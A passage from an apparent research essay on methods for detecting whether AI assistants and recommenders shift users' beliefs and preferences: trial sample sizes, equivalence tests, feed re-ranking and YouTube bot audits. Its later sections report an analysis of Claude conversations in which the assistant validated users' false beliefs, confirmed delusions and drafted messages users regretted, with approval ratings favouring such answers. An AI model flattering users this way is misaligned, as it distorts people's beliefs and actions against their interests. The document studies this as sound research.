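| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

People could choose both the chatbot and a human, yet the share choosing a human fell by 10.3 points in the personal group, compared with 1.5 points in the non-personal group. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. So for some people, AI seems to have replaced human company as the preferred choice, at least in their questionnaire answers.

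The final figures are misleading on their own because the groups started at different levels. On day 28, the personal group was 24.2 points more likely than the non-personal group to choose AI, but the gap was already 11.4 points on day 1, so it grew by 12.8 points. After adjusting for people's first answers, Shi and colleagues estimated that the odds of choosing AI were about three times as high in the personal group (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.4).

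Selective drop-out could explain why the groups started so far apart. The analysis kept only 981 of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey, excluding, among others, those who missed too many daily tasks or hardly used the chatbot. People who dislike confiding in software have more reason to abandon a month of personal conversations than a month of other conversations. If many of them left the personal group, those who remained would have been more open to AI from the start, and perhaps easier to win over. Comparing everyone's first answers by assigned group, including those who later dropped out, would test this.

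Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, but the laboratory experiments include people who did not talk to an AI. After a five-minute conversation with an AI, 70.1% of people said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Before the conversation, 67.7% of the first group and 62.2% of the second had chosen AI, going by the published group sizes. The question changed slightly between the two occasions, but these figures suggest that most of the difference came from people who talked to a human and liked it more than they had expected. Because a comparison group can shift too, researchers need to measure both groups before and after.

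Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded whom people said they preferred to talk to, not whom they turned to. After 28 days of paid conversations with ChatGPT, a participant might tick "chatbot" because it comes to mind easily, or because it had proved more useful than expected. Neither reason would necessarily affect whether they phone their sister after a bad day. A follow-up survey some weeks after the payments stop could ask participants whom they talked to the last time something upset them.

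The more often ChatGPT validated someone's feelings in the conversation logs, the more likely that person was to choose AI at the end. But people who share more problems probably also receive more validation, so a trial would need to vary the validation at random to find out whether it causes the shift.

### Judgment without the assistant

A person can give better answers with an assistant while becoming no better, or even worse, at finding them alone. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each session, they first judged four items alone, then discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

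The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average while they were using it, and people who had started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations.

The judgments at the start of each session are the best measure of lasting skill, because people made them two weeks after last using the chatbot. Their accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The interval includes zero, so this isn't firm evidence that people got worse. But it excludes an improvement of more than about two points, which is quite strong evidence that two sessions in which the chatbot argued people into the right answer had not taught them to find it on their own.

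Accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell further, by a statistically significant 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4. Almost all of the drop came from people accepting fake items as real. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had come to depend on the chatbot within the session, but say mental fatigue could also explain the drop. The study can't separate the two explanations because it had no group that did the same tasks without AI. Such a group would also have shown whether people lost interest over the month, which could have hidden a gain in skill.

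The study also shows how lost skill can look like a better product in an evaluation. The chatbot raised accuracy by 22.4 points in week 0 and by 26.1 points in week 4, so it appeared to have become more helpful. But people's unaided accuracy had fallen by 6.8 points in the meantime, so their accuracy with the chatbot was about three points lower in week 4 than in week 0. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the same problem can arise with any tool. If a company reports only how much its assistant improves on people's unaided work, that figure can rise because their unaided work got worse.

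Rani and colleagues had also removed the items their system misjudged, so the chatbot always argued for the right answer. In ordinary use, assistants are sometimes wrong. The study therefore can't show whether people would have noticed an error, or whether they would have changed a correct answer as readily as they changed a wrong one. A better test would have the assistant argue for the wrong answer on a few items and tell participants afterwards which ones.

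### Measures that the system cannot influence

Researchers can test whether tastes have changed by giving everyone the same choices outside the system's control. Netflix could show both groups in a holdout trial an identical menu of unfamiliar titles, in random order and without predicted ratings. If the groups still chose differently, the menu could not be the reason. For the resident deciding about the forest, researchers might offer ten clips about the site, half on jobs and half on wildlife, and record which she picks. Her choice could still reflect information rather than taste, because she may recognise a presenter from her feed. Unfamiliar presenters would make that less likely.

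The same method could test whether an assistant has changed what people think is good writing. Participants would choose between two letters that make the same argument, one in the assistant's usual style and one in another style. Neither letter would be labeled with its author, since people's opinion of AI might otherwise affect their choice. Giving the choice a real consequence, such as sending the chosen letter to a local newspaper, would discourage careless answers.

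Tests of judgment should use new problems and take place without AI. Researchers should run some of these tests at least a few days after people last used the assistant, because a test straight afterwards mixes lasting effects with tiredness and short-term reliance. They also need a comparison group that spends the same amount of time on the same problems without an assistant. Noticing what is missing matters as much as the final answer. For example, a participant could read a full environmental survey and a summary that omits an endangered species, then say whether the summary is fair.

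Opinions are harder to test because they have no correct answers. Researchers can ask people to judge the same set of cases repeatedly. For example, they might write short descriptions of twelve invented planning disputes and ask who should win each one. A resident's opinion of her local forest may change because a new survey has come out, but no new facts can emerge about an invented forest. If her judgments of the invented cases steadily shift in favour of developers, her priorities have probably changed.

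People also change their answers for no particular reason, so the study must first measure how often this happens. Suppose people reverse 15% of their judgments when they see the same cases again after a week. If users of an assistant also reverse 15% over six months, with no consistent direction, there is no sign of a shift. There is good evidence of a shift if they reverse 25%, most of the extra reversals favour developers, and people without the assistant show no such pattern. People may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them for consistency. Using two matched sets of cases would reduce this problem, with half the participants seeing them in one order and half in the other.

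Some evidence suggests that repeated judgments can be stable enough for this. Adomavicius and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment in which people rated films they had rated before. Their ratings were highly consistent when they saw no prediction, but moved up or down when the researchers showed them a prediction one star above or below their original rating. Someone other than the assistant should therefore ask the repeated questions, without mentioning the assistant's predictions about the person's tastes.

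A study also needs to measure more than one kind of outcome, since a shift may affect some and not others. X's algorithm, for example, changed opinions on policy but not party identification. Researchers should decide beforehand which outcome would count as a shift, because with enough questions, some difference between the groups will appear by chance.

### Survey answers written with AI

Participants in online studies can now paste a question into a chatbot and submit its answer. Common safeguards do little to prevent this. A person who copies answers from a chatbot can pass both the test Shi and colleagues used to screen out automated programs and the attention checks Rani and colleagues used to exclude participants.

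Copying is a particular problem in trials of assistants because the treatment itself may encourage it. Suppose 15% of the treatment group and 5% of the control group let an assistant answer the survey, and its answers differ from people's own by 1 SD on average. The groups will then differ by 0.10 SD even if nobody has changed their mind. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of switching on X's algorithm. If 20% of each group copied, a real shift would instead look a fifth smaller than it was, because the copied answers would be the same in both groups.

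Interviewing some participants in person or by phone would show how much AI use affects the answers collected online. Online surveys can record whether people paste text or leave the page, although this misses anyone who reads an AI's answer from a second screen. Researchers can also ask participants whether they used AI and promise to pay them either way. Excluding everyone who did could create a new difference between the groups, because the assistant being studied may have influenced who copied answers from AI.

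If the resident copies her assistant's answer to a question about the forest, she has delegated the decision to it, as she did when she sent its comment to the public consultation unedited. Researchers can still use the copied answer as evidence of what she does, but they should not count it as a measure of what she believes.

### When the same number means something else

People can also start using a rating scale differently. Suppose the resident rates her best friend 8 out of 10 as a listener. After six months with an assistant that replies instantly and never interrupts, she gives the same friend 6. She may value the friendship less, or she may now reserve an 8 for a kind of attention that no human provides. Health researchers call a similar problem response shift. Patients' idea of good health can change during an illness, which makes their ratings before and after hard to compare.

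As a check, people can rate a few fixed examples alongside their own case. Each time, the resident could also rate descriptions of three invented listeners, one attentive, one average and one distracted. If her ratings of all three also fall by two points, her use of the scale has changed, so the lower rating for her friend is not evidence that her view of her friend in particular has worsened. If her ratings of the invented listeners stay the same, her friend or her view of her friend has changed.

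This check has a limit, because a higher standard for listeners in general can itself be a preference shift. To test whether her preferences have changed, researchers could ask whom she would rather talk to about a problem at work: her friend, her assistant or one of the invented listeners. If she has only started rating more strictly, all her ratings fall but her choices stay the same. If she used to choose her friend and now chooses the assistant, a change in how she uses the rating scale cannot explain it.

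## How many people a study needs to detect a small shift

Even a good measure will miss a small shift if the study has too few people. One openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (SD), seven weeks of X's algorithm by 0.12 SD, and eight weeks of a chatbot's quiet persuasion by 0.034 SD. The last is closest to ordinary use of an assistant, and detecting a shift that small takes about a hundred times as many people as detecting a shift of 0.36 SD.

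### The sample-size formula

People differ from one another far more than an assistant is likely to change them, so two randomly chosen groups will differ slightly even if nothing has happened to either. For two groups of n people each, the standard error of the difference, measured in SDs, is

√(2(1 − r²) / n)

Here r is the correlation between people's answers before the trial and their answers at the end. It is 1 if the first answers predict the last ones perfectly, and 0 if they don't help at all. A survey beforehand lets researchers compare each person's final answer with the one their first answer predicted, which removes much of the variation between people.

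Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that a real effect of size d would give a statistically significant result in four trials out of five. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out for 80% of them to pass that line. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of people needed in each group:

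n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 − r²) / d²

| Shift to detect | People per group, r = 0 | People per group, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | 4,900 |
| 0.12 SD | 1,090 | 390 |
| 0.36 SD | 121 | 44 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, so a study needs many more people when exposure is weak. For example, if only half of the people given an assistant ever discuss the topic with it, the average shift halves and the trial needs to be four times as large.

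A correlation of 0.8 is realistic for feelings about political parties. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) surveyed X users before and after a ten-day experiment. Each extra degree of warmth towards the other party in the first survey predicted about 0.8 degrees in the second. For emotions such as anger and calm, the equivalent figure was 0.4 to 0.6. At a correlation of 0.5, a first survey reduces the required sample by a quarter, so researchers studying less settled preferences will probably need more people.

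Even with r at 0.8, the eight-week chatbot trial, which had about a thousand people per group, could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.075 SD or more. That is over twice the effect it estimated.

### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt by outside researchers to change people's feeds, shows what a study of this size involves. A browser extension intercepted people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit and sent them to the researchers' server for re-ranking. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election and randomly assigned people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative algorithms. Two algorithms reordered posts and comments to favour qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also pushed down insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts,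 either with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties or with ones that both sides were likely to value. The fifth added posts from reliable news organisations.

Across all five algorithms and 9,386 people, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The published standard error of 0.012 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.003 to 0.051 SD. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, although that change was not statistically significant on its own.

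This is modest evidence that re-ranking reduces polarization. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes. If re-ranking had affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, at least one would still have had a 40% chance of appearing significant. The polarization result would not pass the strictest common correction for ten tests. It is encouraging that the estimated effects of all five algorithms were in the same direction, but the researchers compared every algorithm with the same control group, so a chance quirk in that group would affect all five comparisons. If the true effect is 0.027 SD, a repeat study with the same number of participants would fail to detect it about four times in ten.

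The algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. Even the algorithm that added news did not detectably improve knowledge. An index of people's experiences on the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD.

This doesn't contradict the null result of the 2020 experiment on like-minded sources, which could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more. The extension's results may also understate the effect the same algorithms would have if a platform adopted them. The extension worked only on computers, while most social media use happens on phones, and it recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes of active use a day across the three platforms.

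Recruitment was the main difficulty. The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000, mostly on finding participants. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, many removed it within days, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. The plan had allowed for up to about 12,000. Stray and colleagues think some people left because they were confused about when they would be paid. They also report more or less exhausting the capacity of the American market research industry for a few weeks, so spending more might not have sped up recruitment.

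People in the treated and control groups completed surveys at almost the same rate, so there is no sign that drop-out biased the comparison, but drop-out did make the estimates less precise. If a trial of an assistant needs 4,900 people per group at the end and keeps the same share of its participants, it has to start with about 22,000 per group. At the same price per installation, that would cost more than a million dollars.

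### Shorter trials and what they could detect

Piccardi and colleagues also used an extension to re-rank posts on X, but only for a week, after three days of normal use. They targeted posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in an experiment that tested pushing these posts down the feed and 529 were in one that tested adding more of them. Each experiment had its own control group.

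Seeing fewer of these posts made people 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The effect on feelings about the other party was probably larger in this trial than in the longer one by Stray and colleagues. They consider their own 1.5 degrees similar to the first figure, but they measured the gap between the two parties, and about half of the change in their index came from people cooling towards their own side. One possible reason for the larger effect is that people in the shorter trial had more exposure. They had X open on their screens for an average of 44 minutes a day, and the researchers had excluded anyone whose feed contained little politics.

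Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. The interval around the 2.11 degrees implies a standard error of about 1 degree, so no estimate below about 2 degrees could have been significant. If the true effect were 1 degree, every significant estimate in the right direction would be at least about twice the true effect. Piccardi and colleagues used a pilot with 70 people to plan for 95% power to detect effects of 2 to 2.5 degrees, but their published intervals imply only 80% power for effects of about 2.8 degrees in one experiment and 3.3 in the other.

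However, two experiments designed to cause opposite shifts both had the predicted effect. If the posts had no influence, both results would occur by chance less than once in a thousand attempts. So the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The final survey came the day after the experiment, too soon to show whether the effect lasts.

Tests of video recommendations have come closer to ruling out large effects, though only over a very short period. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Either two or three of the four, depending on the person's group, took the same side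 as the video they had just seen. The fourth assigned people a fixed series of videos that either grew more extreme or did not.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. For example, the share of liberal videos conservatives chose fell by 12 percentage points. But opinions hardly moved, except for shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in one of the minimum-wage experiments. Increasingly extreme videos had no detectable effect on opinions.

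The three experiments with recommendations could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on that scale. If people's answers had an SD of 0.25, those shifts would be 0.08 to 0.16 SD. The experiments could then have detected a shift about as large as the one on X, but not one as small as 0.03 SD. Liu and colleagues say that their samples were close to the largest anyone can currently recruit for studies this time-consuming, and that controlled experiments may never detect smaller effects. They also note that participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, which is too short to show what months or years of recommendations would do.

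### Small shifts that add up or level off

A shift of 0.034 SD hardly matters if it happens once, but could matter a great deal if it happens every eight weeks. If nothing fades, it adds up to 0.22 SD in a year. If only 40% of the accumulated shift carries over from one eight-week period to the next, the total approaches

0.034 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.057 SD

and then stops growing. Both possibilities give the same result after the first eight weeks, so an eight-week trial can't distinguish them, however many people take part. The table shows how many people a longer trial would need, assuming r stays at 0.8.

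| Length of trial | Shift if nothing fades | Shift if 40% carries over | People per group needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 0.034 SD | 0.034 SD | Impossible |
| 16 weeks | 0.068 SD | 0.048 SD | 13,600 |
| 24 weeks | 0.102 SD | 0.053 SD | 2,400 |
| 48 weeks | 0.204 SD | 0.056 SD | 260 |

Answers given a year apart are less strongly correlated than answers given a week apart. But even if the correlation, r, fell to 0.5, the 48-week trial would need only about 540 people per group. To find out whether a shift accumulates, extending a trial is far more effective than enlarging it, provided that enough people stay. About three-quarters of the qualified participants finished the ten-day experiment on X, while fewer than a quarter of the people who installed the extension finished the six-month one.

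Stray and colleagues suspect that their estimate is already the long-run effect, because people usually adjust to changes in a platform within about three months, and the new algorithms had been running for three to four months by the final survey. This is plausible for habits such as how often people open an app, but opinions may change more slowly. Comparing the effects measured before the election and before the inauguration could test this, but with an average effect of 0.027 SD and so few people in the final survey, the estimated difference would be very imprecise.

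### Large shifts in a few people

An average can also be small because a system has a large effect on very few people. Suppose that an assistant leaves 99% of its users unchanged and moves the other 1% by 2 SD, enough to take someone with average views to a position more extreme than about 98% of the population. The average shift is

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 SD

If 1% of a hundred million users changed their views dramatically, that would be a million people. But a trial would need about 14,000 people per group to detect the average shift, even with r = 0.8, and the result would look the same as if everyone's views had shifted by a trivial amount.

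Counting the people who move a long way works better. If answers follow a bell curve and r is 0.8, about 0.9% of an unaffected group will move by at least 1.5 SD in a given direction just because people's answers vary. In the group with the assistant, about 1.7% would. Detecting that difference takes roughly 3,300 people per group. Researchers would have to choose the cut-off in advance.

Knowing which users are likely to be affected reduces the required sample even more. If everyone affected belongs to the 10% of users who regularly discuss personal crises with the assistant, the average shift among those users is 0.2 SD, and a trial that recruits only them needs about 140 people per group.

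Most studies look for vulnerable groups using whatever characteristics they have recorded. Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, education, political interest or YouTube use, but these characteristics may not identify the people a recommender could radicalise. In the six-month experiment, the average effect on news knowledge was close to zero, but the estimated effect was a fall of 0.147 SD among non-Democrats and a rise of about 0.05 SD among Democrats. The algorithms may not have caused this difference, because the statistical model, as Stray and colleagues describe it, does not allow for the two groups' knowledge changing differently over the election period regardless of their feeds. The result is a reason to run a further test with party differences as a planned outcome.

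### Showing that a shift is too small to matter

A trial can show that an effect is smaller than some chosen size, but not that it is exactly zero. Researchers first choose the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest shift that would justify action. They then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. The test consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and researchers can rule out such effects if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the chosen limits.

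Suppose the limit is 0.05 SD, which is a change of about 2.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. The results below are based on the published estimates from the six-month experiment.

| Outcome | Estimated change (SD) | 90% interval (SD) | Entirely within ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 | −0.047 to −0.007 | Yes |
| Well-being | −0.003 | −0.034 to 0.028 | Yes |
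| Empathy with the other party | 0.012 | −0.034 to 0.058 | No |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | −0.100 to 0.052 | No |

The change in affective polarization was statistically significant but smaller than the limit. There is good evidence that any average effect on well-being was too small to matter by this standard. The result for knowledge is much less informative, because it is compatible with a fall of 0.1 SD. In an ordinary significance test, the results for well-being, empathy and knowledge would all be labeled "no effect".

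The limit has to be based on the consequences of a shift, and people will disagree about it. Liu and colleagues express one of their results as a change in people's answers, so readers can judge whether it would be worrying without knowing what an SD is. In the gun-control experiment, the largest effect on conservatives compatible with the data was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to 16% of people moving up one step on every five-point question.

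If the true effect is zero and r is 0.8, a trial needs about 2,500 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out average shifts of 0.05 SD. But an assistant that moved 1% of its users by 2 SD could still pass this test, because the average shift would be only 0.02 SD. Researchers therefore need a separate limit on the share of people whose preferences shift by a large amount.

The number of people needed also depends on the length of the trial. If shifts accumulate without fading, an assistant that shifts preferences by 0.05 SD a year shifts them by less than 0.008 SD in eight weeks. An eight-week trial would need about 100,000 people per group to rule out a shift of that size.

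### What a provider could measure

Only the companies that run assistants can easily study groups of that size. Platforms routinely run large experiments on their users, but Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that platforms usually disclose neither the experiments nor the methods. The companies rarely collaborate with academics, and they choose whom to work with.

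A provider with a hundred million users could withhold a new feature from 1% of them and compare this holdout group with another 1% who have it. With a million people in each group, the comparison could detect differences of 0.004 SD in anything the company records automatically, such as how often people ask for advice. Measuring beliefs and tastes would still require a survey. If 5% of each group answered the same questions at the start and the end, the 50,000 respondents per group would be enough to detect or rule out average shifts of about 0.011 SD. The company could also keep the groups in place for a year or more without paying anyone to stay, which would help show whether a shift accumulates.

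Even a 5% response rate may be optimistic. Stray and colleagues placed a survey question in people's feeds every week, but their question about feelings towards the other party received only 2,721 answers over the whole experiment. People who like a new feature might also be more willing to answer questions about it, so the company would need to check for selective drop-out.

With samples this large, almost any difference will be statistically significant, including many too small to matter. Before the trial begins, the company should therefore publish the outcomes it will measure, its smallest effects of interest and the trial's length, ideally after outside researchers have helped to choose them. It should also commit to publishing the results whatever they are. Otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether a reported null result came from the only trial or was the most reassuring of twenty.

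Researchers who can't get a social media company's cooperation can instead build and test their own feeds on a working network, using open platforms such as Bluesky, as Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe. The nearest equivalent for assistants would be a chat service that researchers run themselves, using a model released for anyone to run. They could control every update and keep full records of exposure. But they would have to attract their own users, so the service would be better suited to following a few thousand people for a year than to detecting very small shifts within weeks.

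## Auditing the system with simulated users and conversation logs

Trials with human participants measure preference shifts directly, but they are slow and expensive, and many people drop out. An audit examines the system instead. Researchers can test it with simulated users, which are programs that imitate people, or classify conversations that real people have already had with it. Audits cost much less than trials and can show who gets flattering or one-sided answers, and how often. But they can't show on their own that those answers changed anyone's preferences.

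### What a person wants and what YouTube recommends

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit that compares a person's own choices of videos with YouTube's. A program that clicks on every recommended video may end up with extreme content, but a real person might have found even more extreme videos without any recommendations, so the program's results alone don't prove that YouTube is pushing people towards such content.

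They started with the browsing records of a representative panel of Americans and selected 125 people's viewing histories, each 120 videos long. Of these people, 32 watched almost only centrist news and 93 watched varying amounts of far-right content. For each history, four bots logged in separately and watched the first 60 videos in the same order as the person had, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One bot then went on copying the person for the remaining 60 videos. Another always played the top suggestion in the sidebar, another chose at random from the sidebar, and another chose at random from the homepage. The audit compares them using a simple subtraction:

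gap = partisanship of the person's own choices − partisanship of the recommended videos

A positive gap means the person wanted more partisan videos than YouTube was recommending. A negative gap would mean YouTube was pushing them towards more partisan videos than they would have chosen.

On a scale where 0 is neutral, the baseline gap was positive for all three ways of following recommendations: 0.029 for the top sidebar suggestion, 0.016 for random choices from the sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage. Each far-right video among a person's first 60 added another 0.002 to 0.003, so 30 of them would add 0.06 to 0.09. So the more far-right videos people had watched, the more moderate YouTube's recommendations were compared with what they chose for themselves. The recommendations did not become more extreme as the bots kept watching.

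A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations stopped reflecting an earlier preference. Bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 videos and then switched to copying a centrist one. After about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from those for a centrist user, and this took no longer when the bots had copied the far-right viewer for 120 videos. The homepage changed more gradually, particularly after a long far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch.

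These results describe YouTube in early 2023, when the bots ran. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, and said this cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%. Nobody can run the same test on the older version. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected what YouTube recommended.

The audit is good evidence that YouTube was not steadily pushing these users towards extreme videos at that time. It is much weaker evidence about induced shifts because, like the Netflix viewing model, it can't separate a person's tastes from the influence of past recommendations. A bot that picks at random also behaves differently from a person who looks through 30 suggestions and chooses the most partisan one.

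### The same audit for an assistant

Researchers can adapt this method by giving simulated users different histories and having them ask an assistant the same questions. For the resident who is deciding about the forest, they might set up two kinds of account, one with six months of conversations in which she favours the development and one with no history. Accounts of each kind ask about the forest, either neutrally or in words that favour the development. Raters who don't know which account received an answer then record what share of its points support the development. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

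| Saved history | Neutral question | Question favouring the development |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 58% |
| Six months in favour | 56% | 72% |

Here, stating an opinion moves the answer by 8 percentage points when the assistant has no history to draw on, which suggests ordinary sycophancy. The history moves it by 6 points when the question is neutral. Together they move it by 22 points, well above the sum of 14, so an audit that used only empty accounts or only neutral questions would miss most of the effect. An assistant's answers to the same question also vary. If the share of supportive points in an answer has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, averaging 400 answers for each combination would give a standard error of 1 percentage point.

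Researchers could also measure how quickly an assistant stops relying on a user's old opinion. The simulated resident would tell the assistant that she now opposes the development, and the researchers would count the conversations until the answers she received matched those given to an account that had opposed it all along. Repeating the test after clearing the saved notes would show how much of the delay was due to those notes.

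A difference between accounts may be justified. For example, it is reasonable for an answer to mention jobs if the account shows that the resident is looking for work. The raters should therefore also check whether each answer includes the facts that anyone deciding about the forest would need, such as the presence of endangered species.

### How closely a simulated user resembles a person

A bot can copy a real person more easily on YouTube than in a conversation. On YouTube, it can play the next video in the person's history regardless of what the site recommends, but a person's next message to an assistant usually responds to the assistant's last answer. Once the assistant's answers differ from the recorded ones, the person's recorded messages stop making sense, and researchers need another language model to write new messages as the user.

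Such a model can easily write a realistic first question, but writing a realistic long conversation is much harder. In some of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, people spent 30 to 50 exchanges or more building a story of persecution and treated each agreement from the assistant as proof. A simulated user may never do this unless researchers think to ask for it. Sharma and colleagues also had a model write test conversations for a separate experiment, and they warn that these do not represent realistic use.

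Researchers can check how closely simulated users resemble real ones by giving the model the first half of a real conversation and comparing its next messages with the person's. They could compare message length, how often the user disagrees with the assistant, and when the conversation stops. An audit would be more credible if it reported these comparisons for each kind of user it simulated, because a model might imitate someone in crisis much less accurately than someone planning a holiday.

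A simulated user has no lasting beliefs, so even one that writes exactly like a person would not show that an assistant changes people. If researchers ask it whether the assistant was convincing, its reply depends on the training and instructions of the model simulating the user.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Real conversation logs avoid the problem of imitation. Sharma and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and two outside institutions, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of distortion. Reality distortion affects beliefs about facts, such as the resident's belief that the forest is degraded scrubland. Value judgment distortion can occur when someone lets the assistant decide what is right or matters. Action distortion can occur when someone hands over a decision or action that should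 express their own values, as the resident did when she sent the assistant's comment unedited.

A small language model first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild reality distortion, and confirming a delusion counted as severe. The larger model also summarised the relevant behaviour, and software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations.

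Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), which would be 76,000 a day at a hundred million conversations a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or society, but in under 1% of those about software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all use.

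The assistant rarely invented facts. It caused reality distortion mostly by agreeing with what users already believed, and next most often by giving precise answers to questions that nobody could answer precisely, such as what another person was thinking. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and in most groups of conversations the distortion got worse as the conversations went on. The other two kinds of distortion more often stayed at the same level, while users kept returning for more verdicts or scripts.

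The exact rates are uncertain, and Sharma and colleagues say that their figures are not precise estimates. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated everything as mild would pass on every conversation that a human didn't rate as severe. Errors also matter more when severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the published figure. The differences between topics are more convincing, because random errors would probably not produce a gap as large as the one between relationships and software.

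### Approval and the rise over time

To study approval and changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so training on approval could reinforce answers with that potential.

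Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Users can't mark an assistant down for a belief they don't realise is false. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words in ways that conflicted with their values, and many of those users expressed regret.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. They also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain the whole rise. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase took several months, and a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Claude may also have made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people rated it for those and personal conversations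 made up more of the ratings. The cause of the rise is unknown because the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Potential and actualized influence

The rates for the 1.5 million conversations show how often a conversation could have distorted someone's beliefs, judgments or actions, whether or not it did. Sharma and colleagues call this possibility "potential" and compare it to a doctor's influence over a patient, which creates the potential for harm even when the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest. If the resident asks an assistant to decide whether the development is right, the conversation has potential even if she later ignores the answer.

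Influence is "actualized" when the distortion has occurred. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in what users wrote. They found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 of the 1.5 million) and actualized action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Others regretted sending messages that Claude wrote, and a common complaint was "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actualized value judgment distortion, but their method could detect it only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation.

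Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a probable lower bound, because people may act on an answer and never return to report what happened. But the figures could also overstate how much Claude changed people, since someone who tells an assistant that it has opened their eyes may have held the same belief for years.

Logs can't settle this because they have no comparison group. A person who believes that colleagues are spying on them might have become just as convinced by reading an online forum, or might have calmed down after talking to a friend. Nobody can tell from the transcript which would have happened. Logs also can't explain why rates differ between subjects. The rate for relationships may be high because of how Claude answers questions about them, what people in difficult relationships ask, or both.

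Sharma and colleagues also found higher rates of distortion among users who seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to the assistant, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. These traits could help researchers decide whom to recruit for a trial. But the same model rated both the traits and the distortion from the same transcripts, so part of the association may come from how it rated the conversations.

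A company could compare two versions of an assistant by classifying the conversations from both groups in a holdout trial. This would show whether one version gave more flattering or directive answers, but the company would still have to survey users about their beliefs.

### Linking conversations to repeated surveys

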